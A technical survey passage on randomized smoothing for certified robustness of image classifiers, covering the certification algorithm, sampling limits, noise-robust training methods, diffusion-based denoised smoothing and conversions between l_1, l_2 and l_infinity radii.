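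The radius is also exact for every two-class linear classifier, because smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged. The four-pixel example at the start had a score of 0.9 and a weight vector of length 5. Noise at σ = 0.1 causes a normally distributed change in that score, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the vote share is Φ(1.8), or 96.4%. The certified radius is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, which is the true distance to the boundary.

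For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional example. Let f return "dog" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "cat" everywhere else, with σ = 1. At x = 0 the noise lands outside the dog interval 54% of the time, so g predicts "cat" with a certified radius of only 0.1. But the probability of "cat" is lowest at 0 and rises in both directions, so g predicts "cat" everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

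### The same result as a Lipschitz bound

Levine et al. and Salman et al. later published a more general statement. If p_c(x) is the vote share of class c at x, then Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The theorem follows because a change δ lowers the transformed share of the top class by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The top class therefore stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is smaller than the gap between the two transformed shares at x.

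The factor is 2 instead of the √2 in a Lipschitz network's margin certificate because the bound applies to each class's score separately, not to the whole vector of scores.

The Φ⁻¹ transformation can make the certified radius much larger. The raw vote share has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ, which would give a radius of 2.5σ(p_A − 0.5). For p_A = 0.99 that is 1.23σ, compared with 2.33σ from the theorem, and it could never exceed 1.25σ. The theorem gives a larger radius because Φ⁻¹ accounts for the fact that shares close to 0 or 1 change more slowly than the raw constant allows.

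Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, mention another proof, based on general measures of distance between probability distributions. They also cite 2026 work that connects the hypothesis-testing argument back to differential privacy.

### Estimating the vote by sampling

No one can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Their certification algorithm has four steps:

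1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as a guess at the top class.
2. Run f on many new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often it returns that label. Reusing the first copies would bias the count, because a class may have won the first round partly by luck.
3. Compute a *Clopper–Pearson* lower bound on p_A. This is the smallest vote share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would still have a probability above α, the chosen failure probability. The usual α is 0.001.
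4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise abstain.

If the first step guesses the wrong class, the algorithm usually abstains, because that class's true share of the votes is at most one half, and the lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α. The algorithm also assigns all the remaining votes to a single other class. Cohen and colleagues found that this loosens the bound only slightly, because most votes that don't go to the top class go to one runner-up.

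For example, suppose 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. The lower bound on that label's true share is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.145, slightly less than the 1.163 it would be if the true share were known to be 0.99. With 990 out of 1,000 copies, the bound falls to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

### The ceiling on the radius

The number of samples also limits the radius that the algorithm can return. When all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. The table uses α = 0.001.

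| Unanimous samples | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Increasing the number of samples from 100,000 to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 4.35σ, and certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples. The ceiling applies even to a classifier that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. Plots of certified accuracy against radius therefore drop abruptly to zero at the ceiling, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples.

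A stricter failure probability costs much less. Cutting α from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers the ceiling for 100,000 samples from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

The samples make certification slow. On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer residual network, and 110 seconds per ImageNet image with ResNet-50. They certified 500 of ImageNet's validation images. Certifying all 50,000 at that speed would take about 64 days, compared with less than a minute for LiResNet.

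### What the failure probability covers

With α = 0.001, one run of the algorithm on one input has a probability of at least 99.9%, over its random draws, of either abstaining or returning a radius within which the ideal smoothed classifier g keeps its prediction. The attacker doesn't affect this probability, because a valid radius covers every change to the input smaller than the radius.

The guarantee is that the procedure rarely issues wrong certificates. It doesn't cover any particular certificate, which is either right or wrong. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that a confidence interval guarantees nothing about an individual estimate once we have it.

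A reported certified accuracy can therefore include a few false certificates. Cohen and colleagues call this figure "approximate" and derive a correction. If the algorithm certifies 60.0% of 10,000 test images at some radius with α = 0.001, then with 99.9% confidence the true certified accuracy of g is at least 59.8%. They and most later researchers leave out the correction because it is small.

### The classifier that people can run

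The certificate applies to the ideal g, which no one can evaluate exactly, so a deployed system has to approximate g with a finite vote. Cohen and colleagues use a prediction algorithm that runs f on n noisy copies of the input and abstains if the leading label's advantage over the runner-up could be due to chance. With two classes, 100 copies and α = 0.001, the algorithm returns the leading label only if it gets at least 67 votes. The probability of returning a label that differs from g's is at most α.

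Prediction needs far fewer samples than certification. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per image, was correct on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%. Most of the images on which it abstained with 100 copies were ones that g got wrong anyway.

An attacker can exploit the difference between g and the finite vote. A change slightly shorter than R may leave the top class with just over half the votes. The ideal g still returns the right label, but the deployed algorithm will usually abstain. The certificate therefore rules out a wrong answer, apart from the small failure probabilities, but not an abstention.

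Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. If the top class must keep at least 60% of the vote, the formula from the proof reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.25) = 0.51 for σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. With a 60–40 split, a vote of 1,000 noisy copies almost always picks the top class.

### Using the samples better

Some methods reduce the number of samples or increase the radius without weakening the guarantee. Voráček changes only the statistical method. A count out of n has only n + 1 possible values, so the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval cannot have a failure probability of exactly α for every true vote share. For shares above α^(1/n), it never fails, which makes the certified radius smaller than necessary.

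His *randomized* interval draws a number w uniformly between 0 and 1 and weights the probability of the observed count by w. The failure probability is then exactly α for every vote share, and no valid interval is tighter. With unanimous votes the lower bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n), so w = 0.5 raises the radius for 100,000 samples from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. If w is below α, the bound reaches 1 and the radius becomes infinite. This happens once in a thousand unanimous runs and uses the failure probability that the ordinary interval leaves unused. Repeating the draw until w is small would void the guarantee.

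Voráček's second method saves samples. The standard algorithm has to fix n in advance, because checking the interval repeatedly and stopping when it looks favorable would raise the failure probability. But ten samples may be enough to show that an image can't be certified, and the other 99,990 are then wasted. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every sample, and with probability 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true share. The algorithm can therefore stop as soon as the interval shows whether the image reaches the target radius.

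One construction updates the interval only when the number of samples is a power of two, and allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th update. These probabilities sum to α. Allowing early stopping slightly reduces the largest radius that can be certified. After 131,072 unanimous samples, that radius is 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ if the number of samples had been fixed in advance.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed another of Voráček's confidence sequences against the standard algorithm in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. The sequence cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 hardly changed, going from 41.4% to 40.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.4% to 45.6% on ImageNet.

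Estimating p_B separately, instead of replacing it with 1 − p_A, can also certify a larger radius from the same samples. If the top class has 45% of the vote and no other class has more than 15%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.46σ, while the standard algorithm abstains. But bounding each class separately requires splitting the failure probability α among all the classes, which leaves α/1000 for each ImageNet class.

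In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Delattre, Caillon and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by grouping classes. A first round of samples identifies the top class and the runner-up, and all other classes go into one group. If that group has more votes than the runner-up, the method takes classes out of it and treats them separately. A bound on a group's total share also holds for each class in it. There are usually three to five groups, so each bound gets a third to a fifth of α, and the overall guarantee of 1 − α still holds. Delattre and colleagues also argue that earlier work, including Voráček's, divided α incorrectly when using the two-probability formula. This criticism doesn't affect the standard algorithm, which needs only one bound.

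### Assuming more about the base classifier

Delattre and colleagues also propose a larger radius for the case where the scores of f have a Lipschitz constant L. The worst-case half-space jumps from one class to the other at its boundary. The Lipschitz assumption rules out such a jump, because a full change from 0 to 1 takes a distance of at least 1/L. For L = 4 that distance is 0.25, about twice the noise level at σ = 0.12, so the assumption helps. At larger noise levels, the change is almost a jump relative to the noise, and the advantage disappears.

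This approach needs a proven upper bound on L that is small enough to be useful, and ordinary networks lack one. For a 110-layer residual network trained with noise at σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues used gradient ascent to estimate a local constant of 19, while the product of the layer constants was about 10 billion. The estimate of 19 is not a valid bound, because gradient ascent may miss the steepest direction. They therefore describe the resulting radii as an approximation that helps explain why smoothed networks withstand more attacks than their certificates guarantee.

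The two values are much closer for LiResNet, at 4.8 and 6 with the same training noise, so combining smoothing with a Lipschitz network could in principle give larger radii with a real guarantee.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give up the guarantee for each input in exchange for speed. Their proxy certificate works as follows:

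1. Collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images from the same source as the future inputs, and run the full smoothing certificate on each at a chosen radius r.
2. Add one draw of noise to each image and record the score that the model gives to the predicted class.
3. Set the lowest threshold that few of the images without a full certificate exceed.
4. For each new image, add one draw of noise and approve the prediction if the score exceeds the threshold.

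An attacker may have altered the new image, so the third step must use a lower error rate than the final target. The smoothing bound determines how much lower. To keep false approvals below 5% under attack at σ = 0.5, the rate on the unaltered calibration images must be below 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calibration rule would need about 1,200 images to establish the last of these rates, which probably explains why the basic method has no reported results at r = 0.75.

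The table shows the share of ImageNet images that each method classifies correctly and accepts, using a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5. The last column lists images that the proxy accepted but the full certificate did not.

| l_2 radius | Full smoothing, 2,000 forward passes | Proxy, 51 forward passes | Approved without a full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.25% |
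| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.26% |

Fifty of the 51 passes determine the label, and the other is for the certificate. A slower variant runs the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. At r = 0.14, it uses 829 passes on average and approves 72.4% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. The extra 2.3 points are images that the proxy approves but full smoothing does not.

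The guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that, averaged over future inputs and possible calibration sets, at most 5% of inputs are approved even though an attack within the radius flips their prediction. This bound need not hold for a particular image or class, or if future images come from a different source than the calibration images. The 5% is a share of all inputs, not just approved ones. At r = 0.5 the proxy approves 29% of images, so about one approval in six could be false under the guarantee, although the measured rate was below one in a hundred. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

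### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues avoid nearly all the forward passes by replacing the vote with a formula. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), runs the network once and approximates it near the input by a linear function, so the input noise produces approximately Gaussian scores. LBS converts these into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1, and draws 100,000 samples from it. It then counts how often the top class has the highest probability and uses a Clopper–Pearson bound on that share in Cohen and colleagues' radius formula.

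LBS took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for the standard algorithm. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, it cut the time for a compact network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real vote on noisy images. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution derived from Gaussian scores when those scores vary little. The proof assumes Gaussian scores, so it does not bound the error of the linear approximation that produced them. An LBS radius certifies the real smoothed classifier only if all these approximations are accurate enough at the input being certified.

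Their own results suggest that the approximations can fail badly. At σ = 0.5, a certificate of radius 0.5 requires a vote share of 84%. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, LBS estimates at least this share for the correct class on 81.1% of test images, but the standard algorithm, with 100,000 real votes per image, confirms it on only 0.8%. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, so LBS does not appear to certify the smoothed classifier for most of these images. Its figures don't certify the original network either, since the radius formula applies only to the smoothed classifier.

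## Making the base classifier accurate under noise

A smoothed classifier has a useful certified radius only if its base classifier labels noisy images correctly almost every time. Certifying a radius r at noise level σ requires the correct class to have a vote share of at least Φ(r/σ).

| Noise level σ | Share needed for radius 0.25 | For radius 0.5 | For radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 97.7% | out of reach with 100,000 samples |
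| 0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 1.0 | 59.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% |

An ordinary classifier falls far short of these shares because it was not trained on images with so much noise. Lin and colleagues show that its predictions vary from one noisy copy of an image to the next and its certified accuracy is far below that of a network trained with noise. The two remedies are to train the classifier on noisy images or to remove most of the noise before classifying.

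### Training on noisy images

Cohen and colleagues used *Gaussian augmentation*, which adds fresh noise to every training image. If F(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, the loss is the average over the noise ε of

ℓ(F(x + ε), y),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy and y the true label. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, measured the result on the full CIFAR-10 test set. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 76.6% of images, but it had a certified radius of 0.5 on only 42.2%. On about a third of the images, then, the correct class won the vote but not by enough. The four methods below all try to win it by more. They work with the average probability p̄_c(x), which is the mean of F_c(x + ε) over the noise. Unlike a count of votes, it changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use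 it.

**SmoothAdv**, introduced by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier. It uses PGD and one to eight noise samples to search the ball around each training image for the input x' with the largest −ln p̄_y(x'). It then adds the same noise samples to x' and trains on the results.

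SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and this order matters. Suppose one attack leaves the true class with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 on two noisy copies, and another leaves it with 0.3 on both. The second attack does more damage to the smoothed classifier, because the average probability is 0.3 instead of 0.495. But averaging the two logarithmic losses gives 2.31 for the first attack and 1.20 for the second, so an attacker who maximised the average loss would choose the weaker first attack. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximising the average loss and found the attack ineffective. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier also gave noticeably worse certificates than SmoothAdv.

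**MACER** needs no attack. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius itself into the loss:

−ln p̄_y + (λσ/2) · max(0, γ − ξ), where ξ = Φ⁻¹(p̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(p̄_rival).

The second term applies only to images that the smoothed network classifies correctly. It rewards a larger radius until ξ reaches γ. This cut-off is necessary because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit near 0 and 1. With the paper's setting of γ = 8, the reward stops at a radius of 4σ, just above 3.81σ, the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples.

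**Consistency regularisation**, Jeong and Shin's own method, penalises disagreement between noisy copies of the same image:

ℓ(F(x + ε), y) + λ · ℓ(F(x + ε), p̄(x)).

Two noisy copies per image are enough to estimate the average. At σ = 0.5, training on one graphics card took 8.7 hours, compared with 4.6 for Gaussian augmentation, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv.

**SmoothMix** (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) deals with confident mistakes near a training image. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so if an input at distance 2 from x has the wrong label and a certified radius of 1.5, the radius at x is at most 0.5. The paper found that such mistakes are common. For a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, the true class averaged 66.4% of the vote on test images, while the strongest wrong class averaged 82.0% on adversarial inputs within distance 5.

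The method follows the gradient from x to an adversarial input x̃, with no fixed limit on the distance. It then trains on a point between the two, (1 − λ)x + λx̃, with λ drawn between 0 and 1/2. The target probabilities mix p̄(x) and a uniform distribution over the classes, using the same weights. If the true class has probability 0.9 at x and there are ten classes, its target at the halfway point is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

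### What the training methods gained

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 110-layer residual network. Each entry is the best result among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so no single network achieves a whole row. The first four rows are Jeong and Shin's measurements. The last comes from a compilation by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

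| Training method | l_2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 61.2% | 42.8% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.6% | 57.0% | 37.2% |
| MACER | 69.0% | 55.8% | 34.8% |
| Consistency | 67.5% | 57.6% | 37.8% |
| SmoothMix | 67.9% | 57.9% | 37.2% |

All four methods added roughly 13 to 16 points at the two larger radii, so they differ little. Some of the differences in the original publications came from the choice of test images. Zhai and colleagues reported 71%, 59% and 38% for MACER, but Jeong and Shin traced the discrepancy to the 500 consecutive test images used to compute those figures.

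More data helped mainly at small radii. Salman and colleagues pre-trained SmoothAdv networks on other images and also used unlabelled ones. This raised their best certified accuracy from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25 and from 58% to 63% at 0.5, but only from 38% to 40% at 1.0.

More recent work is less favourable to these methods. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that SmoothAdv, consistency training, SmoothMix and a later method called CAT-RS produced more images with a vote share near 1 than Gaussian augmentation did, but also more with a share near 0. They did better on easy images and worse on hard ones. They also gave easy images relatively more influence during training. Under Gaussian augmentation, the average gradient from an easy image was 0.45 times as large as that from a hard one. The ratio was 0.78 for consistency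 training, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

Sun and colleagues blame the field's habit of ranking methods by average certified radius, which rewards this behaviour. The loss on hard images is not universal, though. In Jeong and Shin's measurements at σ = 0.25, the smoothed MACER network classified 79.5% of images correctly, three percentage points more than the network trained with Gaussian augmentation.

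### Removing the noise first

*Denoised smoothing* leaves the classifier alone and puts a denoiser in front of it, a network that estimates the original image from a noisy copy. The base classifier is then the combination

f(x + ε) = classifier(denoiser(x + ε)).

The smoothing theorem makes no assumptions about f, so it applies unchanged to this combination of denoiser and classifier. A poor denoiser lowers the vote share and therefore the radius, but it cannot make a certificate false. The certificate covers the smoothed combination, not the original classifier.

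*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the idea with custom-trained denoisers, and used it to certify commercial image-recognition services that outsiders can query but not retrain. Its certified accuracy almost matched that of Cohen and colleagues' networks when the denoiser was trained with access to the classifier's internals, but fell short without that access. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 33%, compared with 49% for Gaussian augmentation.

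Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a *diffusion model*, a kind of image generator. Its training images are mixtures of the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where the timestep t sets the amount of noise and α_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as t increases. The model learns to predict the clean image from the mixture. Both the generator and the classifier can be downloaded ready-made. The procedure has six steps:

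1. Convert the image from the usual pixel range of 0 to 1 to the diffusion model's range of −1 to 1. This doubles all distances, so noise of σ becomes noise of s = 2σ.
2. Find the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = s², which means α_t = 1/(1 + s²).
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s and multiply the result by √α_t. The noisy image now has the same form as the model's training images.
4. Run the diffusion model once at that timestep and keep its estimate of the clean image.
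5. Classify the estimate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every noise sample, count the labels, compute the radius with Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, and halve it to return to the 0-to-1 range.

For σ = 0.5, s is 1 and α_t is 0.5, so the third step multiplies the noisy image by 0.71. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.71, which equals √(1 − α_t), the level the model was trained to handle at timestep t. A different σ only changes the timestep, so one diffusion model works for every noise level.

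| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 50 million parameters | 552 million |
| Classifier | ViT-B/16, 87 million | BEiT large, 305 million |
| Classifier's clean accuracy without smoothing | 97.9% | 88.6% |
| Noise samples per image | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Test images | all 10,000 | 1,000 chosen at random |
| Extra data | classifier pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | classifier pre-trained on a larger dataset |

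On CIFAR-10 the pair of networks processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 graphics card, so one certificate took about two minutes.

The ImageNet results improved greatly on earlier work at small radii.

| l_2 radius | Best earlier certified accuracy | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% |

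Carlini and colleagues claim an advantage up to radius 2, but in the results they compile, DRT, a method for training ensembles of networks, is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. They attribute the decline at large radii to the diffusion model, which tends to generate content that was not in the original input when the noise is very strong.

The smaller number of samples probably contributed at radius 3. With σ = 1 and the usual failure probability of 0.001, certifying a radius of 3 with 10,000 samples allows only three wrong votes. With 100,000 samples, the usual number in earlier work, it allows about 100, which is more than three times the error rate.

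### Why one denoising step beat many

Diffusion models normally generate an image in hundreds of steps. Each step predicts the clean image, blends the prediction with the current noisy image, and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues stopped after the first prediction, which saved hundreds of passes per sample and gave correct labels more often.

They argue that the first step has all the available information about the original, and the fresh noise in each later step can only destroy some of it. After many steps the image looks sharp and realistic but may show something other than the original, while a single step gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise describes errors that accumulate over the steps.

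*DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a theoretical reason to prefer the one-step estimate by showing that it approximates the mean of the images the full process would generate. Suppose a noisy image has a 70% chance of showing a dog and a 30% chance of showing a cat. The full process would generate a cat in 30% of runs, losing those votes for "dog". The mean is a blend dominated by the dog, and a classifier may label it "dog" every time.

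This argument applies only to random steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic procedure by Karras and colleagues that runs the diffusion model 35 times and adds no fresh noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0% for a Wide-ResNet classifier and from 71.6% to 73.1% for a ViT. They did not report certified accuracy for this version, which would need 35 times as many passes through the diffusion model.

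Later methods use the diffusion model in other ways. DensePure, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2022, runs the random denoising process several times for each noisy copy and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels, so that one wrongly denoised image has less effect. DiffSmooth denoises once, then applies a second, local round of smoothing with a classifier trained for smoothing, and reports higher certified accuracy than eight earlier methods. Diffusion classifiers need no separate classifier. They run a diffusion model with each possible label and choose the label that gives the smallest prediction error, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

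### Denoiser, classifier or data?

Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments help separate three possible causes of the improvement. The Wide-ResNet in the table has 36 million parameters. Both it and the diffusion model were trained only on CIFAR-10. "Fine-tuned" means the classifier was also trained briefly on denoised images.

| Base classifier | Outside data | l_2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
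|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser of 2020 | No | 56.0% | 41.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion model + Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion model + Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| Diffusion model + ViT | Yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion model + ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Most of the gain at small radii comes from the denoiser. Replacing the custom denoiser with a diffusion model added almost 15 points at radii 0.25 and 0.5 without any outside data, although the classifiers also differed. Diffusion models help partly because they train on many noise levels at once. Carlini and colleagues trained denoisers on different ranges of noise and measured ViT's accuracy on the denoised images at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained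 on the full range.

The large pre-trained classifier, ViT, added another six or seven points, mainly because it is more accurate on blurry images. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on such images closed the gap. After both classifiers were fine-tuned, ViT was ahead by 2.6 points at radius 0.25 and behind by 0.9 at radius 1.0. The deterministic procedure also closed the gap, leaving the two classifiers 0.1 points apart at σ = 0.5. ViT differs from the Wide-ResNet in both architecture and training data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. There is no comparable experiment on ImageNet, where the classifier was much larger than the ResNet-50 used in most earlier work.

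At radius 1.0, none of these combinations matched the best networks trained directly for smoothing, which reached 39.8% without outside data.

### Results in 2026

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for HyCAS, a newer method that combines Lipschitz-bounded layers with random noise inside the network. HyCAS's best certified accuracies are below those of Carlini and colleagues at most radii.

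| Dataset and l_2 radius | Carlini and colleagues (2022), best version | HyCAS (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 65.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54.3% | 41.1% |

The comparison is not like for like, because HyCAS's margin certificate assumes that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Dhar and colleagues argue that each block meets this bound and that a stack of blocks therefore does too. However, the bounds multiply when blocks are stacked, so ten blocks would have a bound of 1,024. Unless the blocks have some further property, the stated radii are too large.

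Their ImageNet baseline for Gaussian augmentation also appears to be wrong. At σ = 0.5, they report 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Zhai and colleagues give almost the same values for Cohen and colleagues' network (46%, 37% and 29%), but at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

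## Comparing radii in the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity norms

A certified radius of 0.5 can be a strong guarantee or a very weak one, depending on the norm, the scale of the pixel values and the size of the image. Work on Lipschitz networks usually reports l_2 radii such as 36/255, and work on interval training reports l_infinity radii such as 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l_2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of only 0.65 grey levels per pixel value if all of them change equally, while an l_infinity radius of 8/255 allows a change of 8.

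### Pixel scale and image size

A radius of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale is 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale and 1.0 on the −1-to-1 scale used in diffusion models. All three norms grow in proportion to the scale, so the same factor converts a radius in any of them.

Normalisation is easier to overlook. Many networks, including all those that Kaulen and colleagues trained, receive images after a preprocessing step has subtracted a mean and divided by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the image becomes 32/255 at the network's input. A verifier that applied a limit of 8/255 to the normalised values would therefore cover changes of only 2/255 in the image. Colour channels often have different standard deviations, so normalisation turns an l_2 ball into an ellipsoid. Multiplying the normalised radius by the smallest standard deviation gives a radius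 that is safe for the original image.

Suppose we double an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four, and enlarge a change to the image in the same way. The change looks the same and has the same l_infinity norm, but its l_2 norm doubles and its l_1 norm quadruples. ImageNet photographs are usually 224 pixels wide, seven times the width of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. For the same pattern of change, an l_2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet therefore allows only the strength that a radius of 0.07 allows on CIFAR-10.

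### Conversion rules

Let d be the number of pixel values, counting each colour separately. It is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for ImageNet at 224 × 224. Every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_2 ≤ d · ‖δ‖_∞.

1. The square of the largest change is one of the terms in the sum of squares, so ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2.
2. Squaring the sum of absolute changes gives all the squares plus products that are never negative, so ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1.
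3. Hölder's inequality, applied to the absolute changes and a vector of d ones, gives ‖δ‖_1 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_2.
4. None of the d squares exceeds the square of the largest change, so ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞. Multiplying by √d gives the last inequality.

The first two are equalities when only one pixel value changes, and the last two when all of them change by the same amount.

A certificate in one norm also covers any ball in another norm that fits inside the certified ball. For example, an l_2 certificate of radius r covers every change to a d-dimensional input with an l_infinity norm below r/√d, because the l_2 norm of such a change is below r.

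| Certificate of radius r in | Implied l_1 radius | Implied l_2 radius | Implied l_infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| l_2 | r | r | r/√d |
| l_infinity | r | r | r |

An l_infinity certificate of radius r implies an l_2 radius of only r. No larger l_2 ball fits inside the certified cube, because changing a single pixel value by slightly more than r leaves the cube.

The square root of d is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, which gives the following l_infinity radii.

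| l_2 certificate | Implied l_infinity radius, CIFAR-10 | Implied l_infinity radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 0.28/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.30/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.60/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 9.20/255 | 1.31/255 |

In the other direction, the next table gives the l_2 radius needed to cover a given l_infinity budget.

| l_infinity budget | l_2 radius needed, CIFAR-10 | l_2 radius needed, ImageNet |
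|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

An l_infinity budget of 4/255 on ImageNet is far beyond what l_2 methods can cover, because covering it requires an l_2 radius of 6.09. With 100,000 samples, randomized smoothing would need a noise level of at least 1.6 to certify any input at that radius. The best ImageNet networks of Salman and colleagues had only 17% certified accuracy at radius 3.5.

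### How much a conversion loses

For a linear classifier, the loss from converting radii between norms can be computed exactly. The four-pixel example at the start had exact radii of 0.225 in l_1, 0.18 in l_2 and 0.1 in l_infinity. Converting the l_2 radius gives 0.18 for l_1 and 0.09 for l_infinity, both smaller than the exact values. For a general weight vector w, the exact l_infinity radius is √d · ‖w‖_2/‖w‖_1 times the converted one. This factor ranges from 1, when all the weights have the same magnitude, to √d, when only one weight is nonzero.

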